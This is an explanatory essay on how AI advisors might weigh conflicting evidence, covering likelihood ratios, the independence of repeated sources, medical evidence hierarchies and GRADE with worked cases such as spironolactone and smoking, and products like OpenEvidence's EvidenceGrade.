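# Which kinds of evidence an AI advisor should weight, and who decides

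## What it means to give evidence weight

An AI advisor is an AI system that people ask for information or recommendations they may act on. AI advisors include general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and specialised products for doctors and other professionals. The sources relevant to a question often agree, but sometimes they conflict. For example, a treatment may do well in a clinical trial while many patients describe it as harmful, or a government agency may disagree with most researchers in the field. The advisor then has to rely on some of the evidence more than the rest. The weight of a piece of evidence is how much it should change a belief, given everything else known. Statisticians and philosophers argued about weight long before AI advisors existed, but a single developer's way of weighing evidence can now shape the answers that millions of people get.

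The clearest public figures on this are about health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. ChatGPT had over 800 million regular users at the time. One in four of them asked about healthcare in a given week, and more than 40 million did so every day. That makes about 200 million people a week, roughly in line with the 230 million OpenAI announced the same month, as reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health as users ask millions of medical questions weekly* (2026). In the United States, about seven in ten health conversations took place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm, when clinicians are often unavailable.

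OpenAI drew these numbers from anonymized messages and, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), from a survey of ChatGPT users run with an AI tool named Knit. Nobody outside the company can repeat the message count. The survey needs more care because OpenAI applies its result to all American adults. It says three in five had used AI tools for their health in the previous three months, but if the respondents were ChatGPT users, as Axios describes them, the share among all adults is probably lower.

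OpenAI describes a ChatGPT user, Rich Kaplan of Seattle, who has a rare and severe clotting disease and whose insurer refused to pay for a therapy his clinician had recommended. He had ChatGPT search for studies, trials and case reports and write a literature review with citations, and he won his appeal in arbitration. The account comes from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, but it illustrates the mix of evidence an AI advisor has to handle. There may be few trials for a rare disease, so it matters a good deal how much a handful of case reports should count.

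Kinds of evidence differ in how people come by them. In a randomized trial, researchers assign treatments by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and treatment. In an observational study, they record what happens without assigning treatments, which lets them cover far more people but leaves open why some got the treatment and others did not. Knowledge of mechanisms, such as how a drug acts on the kidney, lets people predict effects that nobody has measured yet. Expert judgement combines all of these with years of practice, usually in proportions that are hard to state. Testimony is the word of a person or institution that claims to know. First-hand experience is what someone has gone through themselves, such as a patient getting dizzy after every dose. Inherited practice is what a community does because earlier generations found that it worked.

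### The likelihood ratio

There is a standard way to state how much any of these should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets it out in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence if the claim is true) / *P*(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

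Take a person who thinks it 20% likely that a new medicine is causing their cough. A nurse examines them and blames the medicine. Suppose that nurses give this verdict in 60% of the cases where the medicine really is the cause and in 20% of the cases where it is not, so that the verdict is three times as likely if the claim is true. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, and the belief rises from 20% to about 43%. If a pharmacist who knows nothing of the nurse's opinion then works through the dates and doses and reaches the same verdict, with the same error rates, the odds go to 9 to 4, or about 69%. But if the nurse's colleague merely reads out the nurse's note, the belief should stay at 43%. Counting heads among 1,000 people in the same position gives the same results:

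| What the person has heard | Medicine is the cause | Something else is the cause | Share where the medicine is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The nurse blames the medicine | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| The pharmacist independently agrees | 72 | 32 | 69% |
| A colleague only repeats the nurse | 120 | 160 | 43% |

The ratio determines how far a belief moves, but where it ends up also depends on where it started. Someone who started at 2% would move to about 6% after hearing the same nurse. Two people can therefore agree about the weight of a report and still disagree about the conclusion. An AI advisor and a user may disagree for this reason, in which case arguing further about the quality of the report won't resolve the disagreement.

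In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Good defined weight as the logarithm of this ratio, so that the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. Alan Turing used such ratios to break codes in 1941, and he named a small unit of weight, the deciban, which Good describes as about the smallest change in evidence that human judgement can detect. One deciban multiplies the odds by roughly 5/4. The nurse's verdict comes to a little under 5 decibans. Evidence can also count against a claim. In Good's example, a loaded die lands on six a third of the time, so each six doubles the odds that the die in hand is loaded, and each throw of any other number multiplies them by 4/5.

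Good adds that what someone should do usually depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. A 43% chance that a medicine causes a cough may be reason enough to switch if an equally good alternative is available, but not if the medicine is keeping the person alive.

Outside a few areas, hardly anyone can put numbers on these ratios. One exception is diagnostic testing, where the ratio for a positive result is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. For most questions, people fall back on an evidence hierarchy, which ranks kinds of evidence by how much people trust them in general. The best-known hierarchies are in medicine, where GRADE is the most used. A hierarchy is in effect a rough guess about which kinds of evidence tend to have ratios far from 1, and it may be a good guess on average but a poor one in a particular case.

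### Repetition and independence

The colleague who reads out the nurse's note illustrates a problem that the philosopher Goldman (2001) discusses at length in *Experts*. He asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many are on each side. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a follower after hearing from the guru adds no evidence.

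When two people, X and Y, both assert a claim, the joint likelihood ratio is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a second fraction, which is the probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false. For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y adds no weight. Y also adds no weight by agreeing at random. If the nurse's colleague passes on a random half of the nurse's verdicts, then in the table above 60 people and 80 people hear the verdict twice, and the share is still 43%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add weight, Y must be more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. This can happen if Y looked at the matter separately, as the pharmacist did, or heard X's reasons and tested them against objections that X had not considered.

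Reports are independent evidence when they rest on separate observations rather than repeating the same one. Philosophers disagree about how much independence to presume. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they have some reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that this presumption is unsafe because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects to Goldman that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general. It might fail, for example, when a family doctor follows a specialist. The doctor has first picked that specialist out from others, and if the doctor picks well, the choice is some evidence that the specialist is good. Goldman's formula can account for this case, since such a doctor is more likely to be following someone who is right, but the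 case still shows that "they only copied it" is too quick a dismissal.

This is a practical problem for AI systems, because a web search can easily return a dozen pages that all go back to one press release. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating information from less credible sources can reverse a language model's preference for more credible ones.

### Reliability and relevance

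Evidence is reliable if it is right about what it covers, and relevant if it bears on the question someone is asking. It can be entirely reliable and still be irrelevant. Goldman cites industry funding as a well-known threat to reliability. In a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies.

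The history of the heart drug spironolactone shows how much the two can differ. *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (1999) reported the RALES trial, in which investigators randomly assigned 1,663 people with severe heart failure to the drug or a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of 24 months, because the benefit was already clear. By then, 46% of the placebo group had died, compared with 35% of the group on the drug. Dangerously high potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia), a known risk of combining spironolactone with certain other heart drugs, was rare in both groups. By the usual standards, this is very reliable evidence.

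Doctors acted on it quickly. *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004) linked the prescription and hospital records of more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario. Among those who had recently been in hospital with heart failure and took the other drugs in question, prescriptions of spironolactone rose from 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 149 in late 2001, and admissions for hyperkalaemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000. The researchers estimated 73 more hospital deaths in 2001 than expected and found no significant fall in deaths from all causes.

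*Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* reports that patients in ordinary care were older than those in RALES (78 on average, compared with 65) and more often women (50%, compared with 27%). Some doctors also gave the drug to patients who did not meet the trial's criteria. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites an American study in which this was true of 31% of the patients who got the drug, because their kidney function was too poor or their potassium already too high. The Ontario result may not hold everywhere. The University of Dundee reported a Scottish study of patients in the community, and one of its researchers, Professor Fahey, called the results "reassuring".

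Records of ordinary patients cover people more like the patients in question, but they can be less trustworthy about what a drug does to them. When researchers tried to reproduce RALES from such records, carefully matching treated patients with similar untreated ones, the drug appeared to raise the risk of death substantially. Doctors had probably given it to people who were already doing worse, in ways that the matching missed.

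Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, argues that judging a trial's relevance takes clinical knowledge of the condition and its treatment more than statistical skill. *Randomised trials in context* presents the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment worked for some of the people in it, but that claiming it will work for others requires further evidence. For spironolactone, some of that further evidence is knowledge of how the drug works. It makes the body retain potassium, which failing kidneys clear poorly, so it is riskier for people whose kidneys are failing.

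A likelihood ratio depends on both the evidence and the claim being tested. RALES has a high ratio for the claim that spironolactone saves lives among people like those enrolled, but a much lower one for the claim that it will help a particular woman of 80 with weak kidneys. An AI advisor may therefore advise her badly even if it correctly quotes the trial's reliable finding of a 30% reduction in the risk of death.

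### Who sets the weights in an AI system

One question is whether an AI advisor should apply the same evidence hierarchy to every subject (a fixed ranking) or follow the rules that each field or community uses to judge evidence on its own questions (domain norms). A fixed ranking is easier to state in advance and to check, but it works poorly for subjects in which the top kind of evidence cannot exist. For example, nobody can run a randomized trial on where a virus came from. Domain norms suit such subjects better, but Goldman points out that a research community competing for money and recognition may apply lax standards to its own results, and that outsiders will struggle to notice.

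The weight an AI system gives to evidence can be influenced in at least five places, and the people who control them may disagree or not even know of each other's choices. A model learns from its training data which sources other writers treat as authoritative, and *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) links the similar source preferences of different models to the large collections of web text they share. In human feedback, people rate a model's answers during training and so reward some ways of handling evidence over others. A developer can set explicit rules about evidence in a behaviour document, a published text on how its models should behave. Whoever assembles the retrieval index, the collection of documents that a system searches before it answers, determines which evidence it can find. A company that deploys the model in its own product can also add instructions.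 For example, a hospital might instruct it to follow the hospital's own guidelines ahead of anything else.

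## How medicine grades evidence

Evidence hierarchies took hold in medicine partly because respected experts had made confident mistakes. In the 1980s, many cardiologists prescribed encainide or flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and these drugs suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled people in whom the drugs did suppress the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

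In 1992, a group led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada published the manifesto of what they called evidence-based medicine. They argued that intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning about how the body works are not sufficient grounds for treating a patient. They said doctors should learn to find clinical research and judge it for themselves, even if that meant disagreeing with senior colleagues.

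Rankings of study types are older than the manifesto. In 1979, a Canadian task force on routine health checks put randomized trials first and expert opinion last. Later authors drew such rankings as a pyramid, and *How to Tell Strong Evidence from Weak Evidence*, by Travis M., describes a typical one. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and often pool their results in a meta-analysis, are at the top. Randomized trials come next, followed by cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and case-control studies, which compare the pasts of people with and without a disease. Surveys, case reports, animal studies and reasoning about mechanisms rank below these, and personal stories are at the bottom. One researcher has counted 195 versions of the hierarchy.

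The same article gives an example of why trials rank above observation. Many observational studies had found less lung cancer among people who ate more beta-carotene, a pigment in vegetables, and antioxidants offered a plausible explanation. But when researchers gave people beta-carotene supplements in randomized trials, lung cancer became more common. In the observational studies, the people who ate the most vegetables had probably also smoked less and exercised more.

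An evidence pyramid ranks studies only by their design, so a badly run trial can rank above an excellent cohort study. Travis M. therefore limits the ranking to well-run studies, but someone still has to decide which studies are well run and what to do when they disagree.

### GRADE step by step

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) gives one grade to all the evidence on a single outcome of a treatment. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. Reviewers first choose up to seven outcomes that matter to patients, including harms. They then grade the evidence for each one separately, because the same trials may provide good evidence about pain and poor evidence about rare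 side effects.

The grade is high, moderate, low or very low, and it rates the certainty of evidence, meaning how sure one can be that the true effect is close to the estimate. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies starts at low, because the people who received a treatment may have differed from those who did not in ways that statistical adjustment does not remove. Raters then consider five reasons to lower the grade, usually by one level each, or by two if the problem is very serious. The examples below come from Schünemann and colleagues.

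| Reason to rate down | The worry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results | In the only study of long-term results of surgery for slipped discs, the surgeon rated the outcome and knew who had had the operation |
| Inconsistency | Results differ widely and nobody can explain why | Trials disagree about how much probiotics shorten diarrhoea in children on antibiotics |
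| Indirectness | The people, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question | Most people in the trials have diabetes, but the question is about everyone at risk of heart disease |
| Imprecision | There are too few participants or events to pin down the effect | In children over five, probiotics might cut cases of diarrhoea by almost half or raise them by a fifth |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results are probably missing | Fourteen small studies, most with heavy sponsor involvement, all together enrolled only 1,432 people with haemorrhoids and found large benefits |

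Publication bias can be severe. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, cite a study that compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against what journals published. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 (94%), although the FDA judged only about half of the 74 trials positive.

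Risk of bias is harder to handle when a review includes both good and bad studies. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, patients given steroids left hospital one day earlier on average in the well-run trials and more than four days earlier in the weaker ones. The reviewers used only the well-run trials and did not lower the grade. If the two groups of trials had agreed, the reviewers could have pooled them all, because a study with a flawed design may still get the right answer.

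Raters can also raise a grade, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases work against the result, as when sicker patients received a drug and still did better. Guyatt and colleagues suggest raising the grade one level when the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels when it changes the risk more than fivefold. Putting babies to sleep on their fronts multiplies the odds of sudden infant death by about four and a half, which would raise the grade of that evidence from low to moderate.

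A guideline panel recommends for or against a treatment, either strongly or conditionally, in a separate step from grading certainty. It considers the benefits, the harms, how much people value each of them and often the cost, so the grade alone does not determine what anyone should do. For example, if it is highly certain that a treatment's benefit is tiny, the panel may have a good reason not to recommend it.

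### Flight stockings from start to finish

In *Compression stockings for preventing deep vein thrombosis in airline passengers*, Clarke, Broderick and colleagues (2021) used GRADE to assess whether tight stockings prevent blood clots on long flights. They found 12 randomized trials with 2,918 passengers and could pool nine of them for the main outcome. Researchers in these trials examined the passengers' legs after landing, so they also found clots that the passengers had not noticed.

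| Outcome | People with data | Without stockings | With stockings | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein clot without symptoms | 2,637 | 47 people | 3 people | High |
| Clot in a surface vein | 1,804 | 12 people | 4 people | Moderate |
| Swelling, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 1,246 | Average of 6 to 9 | 4.7 points lower | Low |
| Deep vein clot with symptoms, clot in the lungs, or death | 2,821 | None | None | No estimate possible |

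All three graded outcomes started with a rating of high because the evidence came from randomized trials. For symptomless deep vein clots, the odds ratio was 0.10, meaning stockings cut the odds of a clot by about 90%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was a 75% to 96% reduction, and the reviewers kept the rating at high. For surface clots, the interval ran from an 82% reduction to a 13% increase, so they lowered the rating one level for imprecision. They lowered the rating for swelling two levels because nobody had validated the scale and the people who scored the legs knew who had worn stockings. The reviewers also noted that the same investigators had run all six pooled trials on swelling, so those trials are not fully independent evidence.

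Even the high grade is open to question, because it rests on only 50 clots, and very large effects based on few events often shrink when more data come in. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer a rule of thumb that when an effect is large, raters should consider lowering the grade if the upper end of the range for the odds ratio is at least 2.5 times the lower end. For the stockings, it is about six times (0.25 against 0.04). A team that followed this newer advice might well choose a lower grade, but it would still conclude that stockings prevent many of these clots.

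The review assumes that 10 in 1,000 low-risk passengers would get a symptomless clot without stockings, and that 1 in 1,000 would with them. Nobody in the trials died or had a clot with symptoms. The American Society of Hematology (2018) says that long-distance passengers without a raised risk of clots do not need compression socks, but that those at substantially higher risk may benefit. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis on flights* reports similar advice from American chest physicians, who suggest stockings for high-risk passengers. This advice is compatible with the review, since one can be sure that stockings prevent symptomless clots and still doubt that most people should wear them. An AI advisor would be wrong to treat "high-certainty evidence" as a recommendation that everyone wear them.

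### What randomization secures

The philosopher John Worrall disputed the special status of randomized trials in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002). Random assignment can, by chance, put more frail patients in one group. Researchers can check for imbalances in age or blood pressure, but not in factors nobody has thought of, which may be indefinitely many. In any one trial, at least one of these is probably out of balance. The groups are certain to match only on average over endless repetitions of the trial, which nobody carries out. Worrall grants that randomization stops doctors from steering healthier patients towards the treatment they favour, but thinks there are other ways to prevent this.

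He also worries that insisting on trials can do harm. In the 1980s, hospital records suggested that most newborns with a certain kind of lung failure died on ordinary treatment, and that most survived if a machine temporarily did the work of their lungs. Doctors nevertheless ran several randomized trials. In a British trial published in 1996, 54 of the 92 babies assigned to ordinary treatment died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to the machine. If the earlier records were good enough to act on, some of those deaths were avoidable.

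*Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2013), by the statistician Stephen Senn, answers the argument about hidden factors. The groups do not have to match on every factor, because only the combined effect of all the factors on the outcome matters. If hidden factors have a strong effect, outcomes will vary a lot within each group, which widens the confidence interval. The usual calculation of the interval therefore allows for bad luck in the assignment, although it cannot remove it.

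Senn's reply seems right for most drugs, whose effects are modest. Matching patients on known factors is a poor substitute for random assignment, as shown by the attempt to reproduce the spironolactone trial from patient records. Worrall's case is stronger when the effect is dramatic. Guyatt and colleagues accept this for treatments such as insulin for a diabetic emergency or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. Patients did so badly before these treatments, and so much better with them, that nobody has thought even a formal observational study worth doing.

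### Smoking and lung cancer

Smoking is a hard case for any hierarchy that ranks observational studies low, because researchers could not assign people to smoke for thirty years. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 hospital patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Hill knew the value of randomization, having designed the trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that many regard as the first modern randomized trial.

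He and Doll then followed about 40,000 British doctors. In 1956, they reported yearly lung cancer deaths of 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smokers, 0.47 among light smokers, 0.86 among moderate smokers and 1.66 among heavy smokers. Heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of non-smokers.

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had done most to establish randomization in experiments, was not convinced that smoking caused cancer. He suggested that some people might have genes that both made them want to smoke and gave them cancer. Fisher was a paid adviser to the tobacco industry, but his objection was reasonable, and a similar one turned out to be right about beta-carotene.

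Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959 with a piece of algebra. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, then smokers will get lung cancer more often than non-smokers by a factor of

(1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1))

However large *k* is, this cannot exceed *p*₁/*p*₀. To explain a 24-fold difference, the gene would have to be at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. If even 5% of non-smokers carried it, 120% of heavy smokers would have to, which is impossible. Nobody had found a gene with anything close to a 24-fold difference in frequency between the two groups.

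Someone who acted only on evidence from the top level of a pyramid would have waited forever for a trial of smoking. Under GRADE, the evidence would start at low and rise two levels to high for the size of the effect alone, without counting the steady increase in risk with the number of cigarettes. The thresholds for rating up rest on similar reasoning. According to Guyatt and colleagues, modelling studies found that hidden differences between groups are unlikely to explain a doubling of risk, and very unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

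A risk of disease that rises with dose is weaker evidence of causation than it may appear. Several studies found that the risk of pancreatic cancer rose with the number of cups of coffee people drank. Smoking was the real cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

GRADE therefore gives the right result for smoking, but partly because smoking is so dangerous. Non-smokers who live with a smoker are about 20% to 30% more likely to get lung cancer than other non-smokers. That difference is far too small to earn the evidence a higher grade for effect size, yet public health authorities accept that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, partly because it contains the same carcinogens that smokers inhale.

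### Evidence about mechanisms

GRADE has no separate step for that kind of reason. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause in medicine usually takes both evidence that the cause and the effect go together and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. Williamson and others later formed the group EBM+, which wants reviewers to assess evidence about mechanisms explicitly, alongside trials and observational studies. For second-hand smoke, they would count the chemistry of the smoke and the cancers it causes in animals, and would probably end up more certain than someone who looked only at the 20% to 30% figure.

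The obvious objection is that doctors had a mechanism for the heart-rhythm drugs tested in CAST, and it led them to prescribe drugs that killed some patients. Defenders of mechanisms can answer that the evidence for this one was poor. Doctors knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but nobody had shown that suppressing them prevented deaths, and there were already signs that such drugs could provoke dangerous rhythms. A careful assessment of the mechanism would have exposed the gap. GRADE raters could have reached the same conclusion by rating the evidence down for indirectness, since extra beats are only a stand-in for the outcome that patients care about.

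Aspirin poses another difficulty for the claim that both kinds of evidence are necessary, because doctors used it for pain for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it works. Russo and Williamson can reply that they require only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of which one. But a large, well-run trial is itself evidence that a mechanism exists, so their requirement adds little when good trials are available. It matters most when trials are missing, small or done on the wrong people.

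### Carrying a result to other patients

Trials often study people who differ from those the results are applied to, as the spironolactone case showed, and this problem is central to Nancy Cartwright's criticism. *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), which she wrote with Jeremy Hardie, discusses a nutrition programme that taught mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu how to feed their children better. When a similar programme in Bangladesh had disappointing results, one explanation was that mothers there often did not control the family's food, because men did the shopping and mothers-in-law shared out the meals. If so, the programme depended on mothers being able to act on what they learned, and more evidence from Tamil Nadu would not have revealed that mothers in Bangladesh often couldn't.

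GRADE raters can lower a grade for indirectness when the people in a trial differ from the people the question is about. Cartwright's objection still has some force, because a doctor who sees the lower grade knows to be less confident but doesn't know which difference matters.

The relative effects of drugs tend to be fairly stable across groups of patients, even when their starting risks are very different. Schünemann and colleagues point to studies that support this, and give the example of a treatment that cuts risk by a quarter, which would bring a risk of 80% down to 60% and a risk of 20% down to 15%. Four times as many people would benefit in the first group. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of questions and answers about the simplified version of GRADE, adds that real differences in relative effect are much rarer than differences in starting risk.

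This suggests that an advisor, human or AI, should by default apply the trial's relative effect to the patient's own risks, for harms as well as benefits. The 80-year-old with weak kidneys, for example, may get the usual relative benefit from spironolactone but starts with a much higher risk of harm. Cartwright's warning applies most to programmes that depend on how people live, and to patients whose bodies handle a drug differently.

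### Judgement inside the grades

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues in *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?* (2011) that pooling studies does not make the result objective. Reviewers have to decide which studies to include, how to judge their quality and how to combine them, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions from the same literature. In an extreme case, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero looked at 106 reviews of second-hand smoke in 1998 and found that 39 had concluded it was not harmful. Authors with links to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those 39.

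Honest reviewers also make different choices. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews with different rules for when a study counts as having a high risk of bias. One team required a single serious flaw, another two flaws out of seven, and a third three out of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one questionable, but say that the right number may be impossible to settle because nobody knows how often a flaw in the method distorts a result. The dispute about the British guideline on chronic fatigue syndrome included a related disagreement over how far to mark down trials in which patients know what treatment they are getting.

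The grade also depends on what the raters want to be certain of. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, the pooled trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a range from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole range supports the claim that steroids prevent some deaths, so certainty in that claim can stay high. If the claim is that they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, part of the range falls short, and raters should lower the grade. If the minimum is 5, the grade can stay high. Guyatt and colleagues say that the values of patients or the public should determine this minimum, so the grade includes a value judgement before the panel starts to discuss a recommendation.

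Defenders of GRADE reply that it makes these choices visible, so that other people can challenge them. Cochrane requires reviewers to justify each change of grade, ideally after two people have worked independently and then agreed. Some evidence suggests that the structure also helps raters agree. Reem Mustafa and colleagues (2013) asked 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then using GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single pair of raters rose from 0.27 to 0.72. But higher agreement does not show that the ratings were correct, and these raters had helped to develop the system and may have shared habits that outsiders lack.

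The advice on Clarity Research's page makes Stegenga's worry harder to dismiss. It tells raters that grades should reflect their "educated, thoughtful gestalts", and that if a grade feels wrong, they have probably misapplied the method. One reader asked about trials in which a treatment might cut deaths by 25% or raise them by 13%. The reply advised taking off two levels for imprecision, but perhaps only one if the evidence had already lost a level for something else and "very low" seemed too harsh. This approach may well produce sensible grades, but it also means the steps sometimes explain a judgement the raters had already made.

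### Who writes and revises GRADE

The GRADE Working Group develops GRADE, which no government or medical regulator owns. According to its *What is GRADE?*, the group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration, membership is open to anyone interested, and more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries have endorsed or use GRADE. A Guidance Group of up to 12 people acts as the Working Group's executive committee and helps set policy. Smaller project groups draft new guidance and present it to the wider membership for comment. The Working Group welcomes criticism but discourages people from using modified versions of GRADE.

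GRADE now has two main versions. In 2025, Guyatt and colleagues published Core GRADE, a simplified version in seven papers, without formal endorsement from the working group. Guyatt (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, says the existing guidance had become out of date and badly organised because it was scattered across twenty years of papers. The working group still lists three reasons to rate evidence up, but Core GRADE drops the one about biases that work against the result. It also limits raters to two thresholds, any effect at all or an effect large enough to matter to patients, because users had found it difficult to separate small, moderate and large effects.

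The working group has moved further toward thresholds. Cochrane (2025) announced a new official GRADE Book with "major changes" to the method, built around the size of effect at which a decision would change. The definition of certainty had already shifted to confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues trace that definition to 2017 in *GRADE Certainty Ratings*. The people behind the two versions overlap, since Monica Hultcrantz sits on the Guidance Group and co-wrote Core GRADE papers. Still, a grade of "moderate" can mean different things depending on the version and the threshold behind it. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook*, which the new book is replacing, remains online with its outdated sections labelled, so reviewers and the AI tools that now apply GRADE could easily mix up the versions.

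The role of observational studies is also changing. *GRADE Guidance 44* (Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues, February 2026) sets out when they can supplement trials or even replace them. Raters grade both kinds of evidence and check whether the results agree and whether one kind is strong where the other is weak. For example, large observational studies may make up for trials that were too small to detect a rare harm.

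In March 2026, the working group also tightened its rules for good practice statements, which guideline panels use for advice so clearly beneficial that formally grading the evidence would waste time. The change is meant to stop panels from using these statements inappropriately or too often, according to Recerca Sant Pau's *New Criteria Established to Distinguish Good Practice Statements and Evidence-Based Recommendations* (2026).

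## Medical AI products that rank their sources

Cochrane and similar groups have formally graded the evidence on only a fraction of the questions that come up in a clinic. The American company OpenEvidence (2026), which runs a medical search engine and chatbot for clinicians, wants software to cover the rest. In July it launched EvidenceGrade, a feature that automatically grades the published evidence behind the chatbot's answers. More than 690,000 verified US physicians were using OpenEvidence that month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The product is free for them because it is supported by advertising.

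### EvidenceGrade

OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, told Fierce Healthcare that the system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores all the papers it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance, taking account of the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly they apply to the question. These criteria all have close equivalents in GRADE. Nadler did not mention publication bias, which is hard for a system that searches the published literature to detect. For example, it could not have retrieved the 22 unpublished antidepressant trials.

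The clinician sees a letter grade with the answer, along with a display of how the system assessed the evidence.

| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best designs achievable for the question: randomized trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as small samples, stand-in outcomes, or observational evidence about a treatment |
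| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with serious problems of several kinds |
| D | Case reports, case series, laboratory or animal studies, or reasoning from mechanisms |
| U | The system could not assign a grade |

The four letters look like GRADE's four levels, but an A means that the evidence comes from the best designs achievable for the question. The cohort studies of smoking could therefore earn an A without anyone having to rate them up. That is sensible for questions that trials can't answer, but the best achievable evidence may still be weak. For a rare disease, a well-run registry may be the best evidence achievable and still leave doctors unsure whether a treatment works. GRADE would start that evidence at low, while EvidenceGrade could give it an A, which a hurried doctor might easily read as "certain".

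A guideline with a strong recommendation can also earn an A. But guideline panels sometimes strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for example when the patient would probably die without it. This is one reason GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A guideline is also not independent of the trials it cites, so an answer that cites both has less support than its reference list suggests.

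EvidenceGrade also gives a single letter to the whole answer. In the review of flight stockings, the GRADE ratings ranged from high to low depending on the outcome, and it is hard to see how one letter would convey that range to a doctor whose patient asks whether to wear the stockings.

The launch announcement contains no figures on how often the letter grades match the judgement of people trained in GRADE. Samuel Finlayson, one of the physicians who led the work, called the feature "a starting point" that would improve with help from clinicians. iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?*, from another company in the clinical AI market, proposes that independent GRADE-trained reviewers work through questions EvidenceGrade has already graded. The reviewers would sometimes disagree, so a fair target would be for EvidenceGrade to agree with them about as well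 as they agree with each other. Grades that are too high would be the most serious errors, since a doctor may act on an undeserved A but will probably look further after a D.

### OpenAI's medical index

OpenAI has focused more on which sources its models can search. ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version for hospitals that OpenAI (2026) launched in January, draws on public health guidance, clinical guidelines and millions of peer-reviewed studies, and it cites what it uses. On 24 November, the company offered outside developers "healthcare configurations" of its models, according to a release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). When a developer turns on web search, these models can search a dedicated healthcare index to find, compare and summarize medical evidence.

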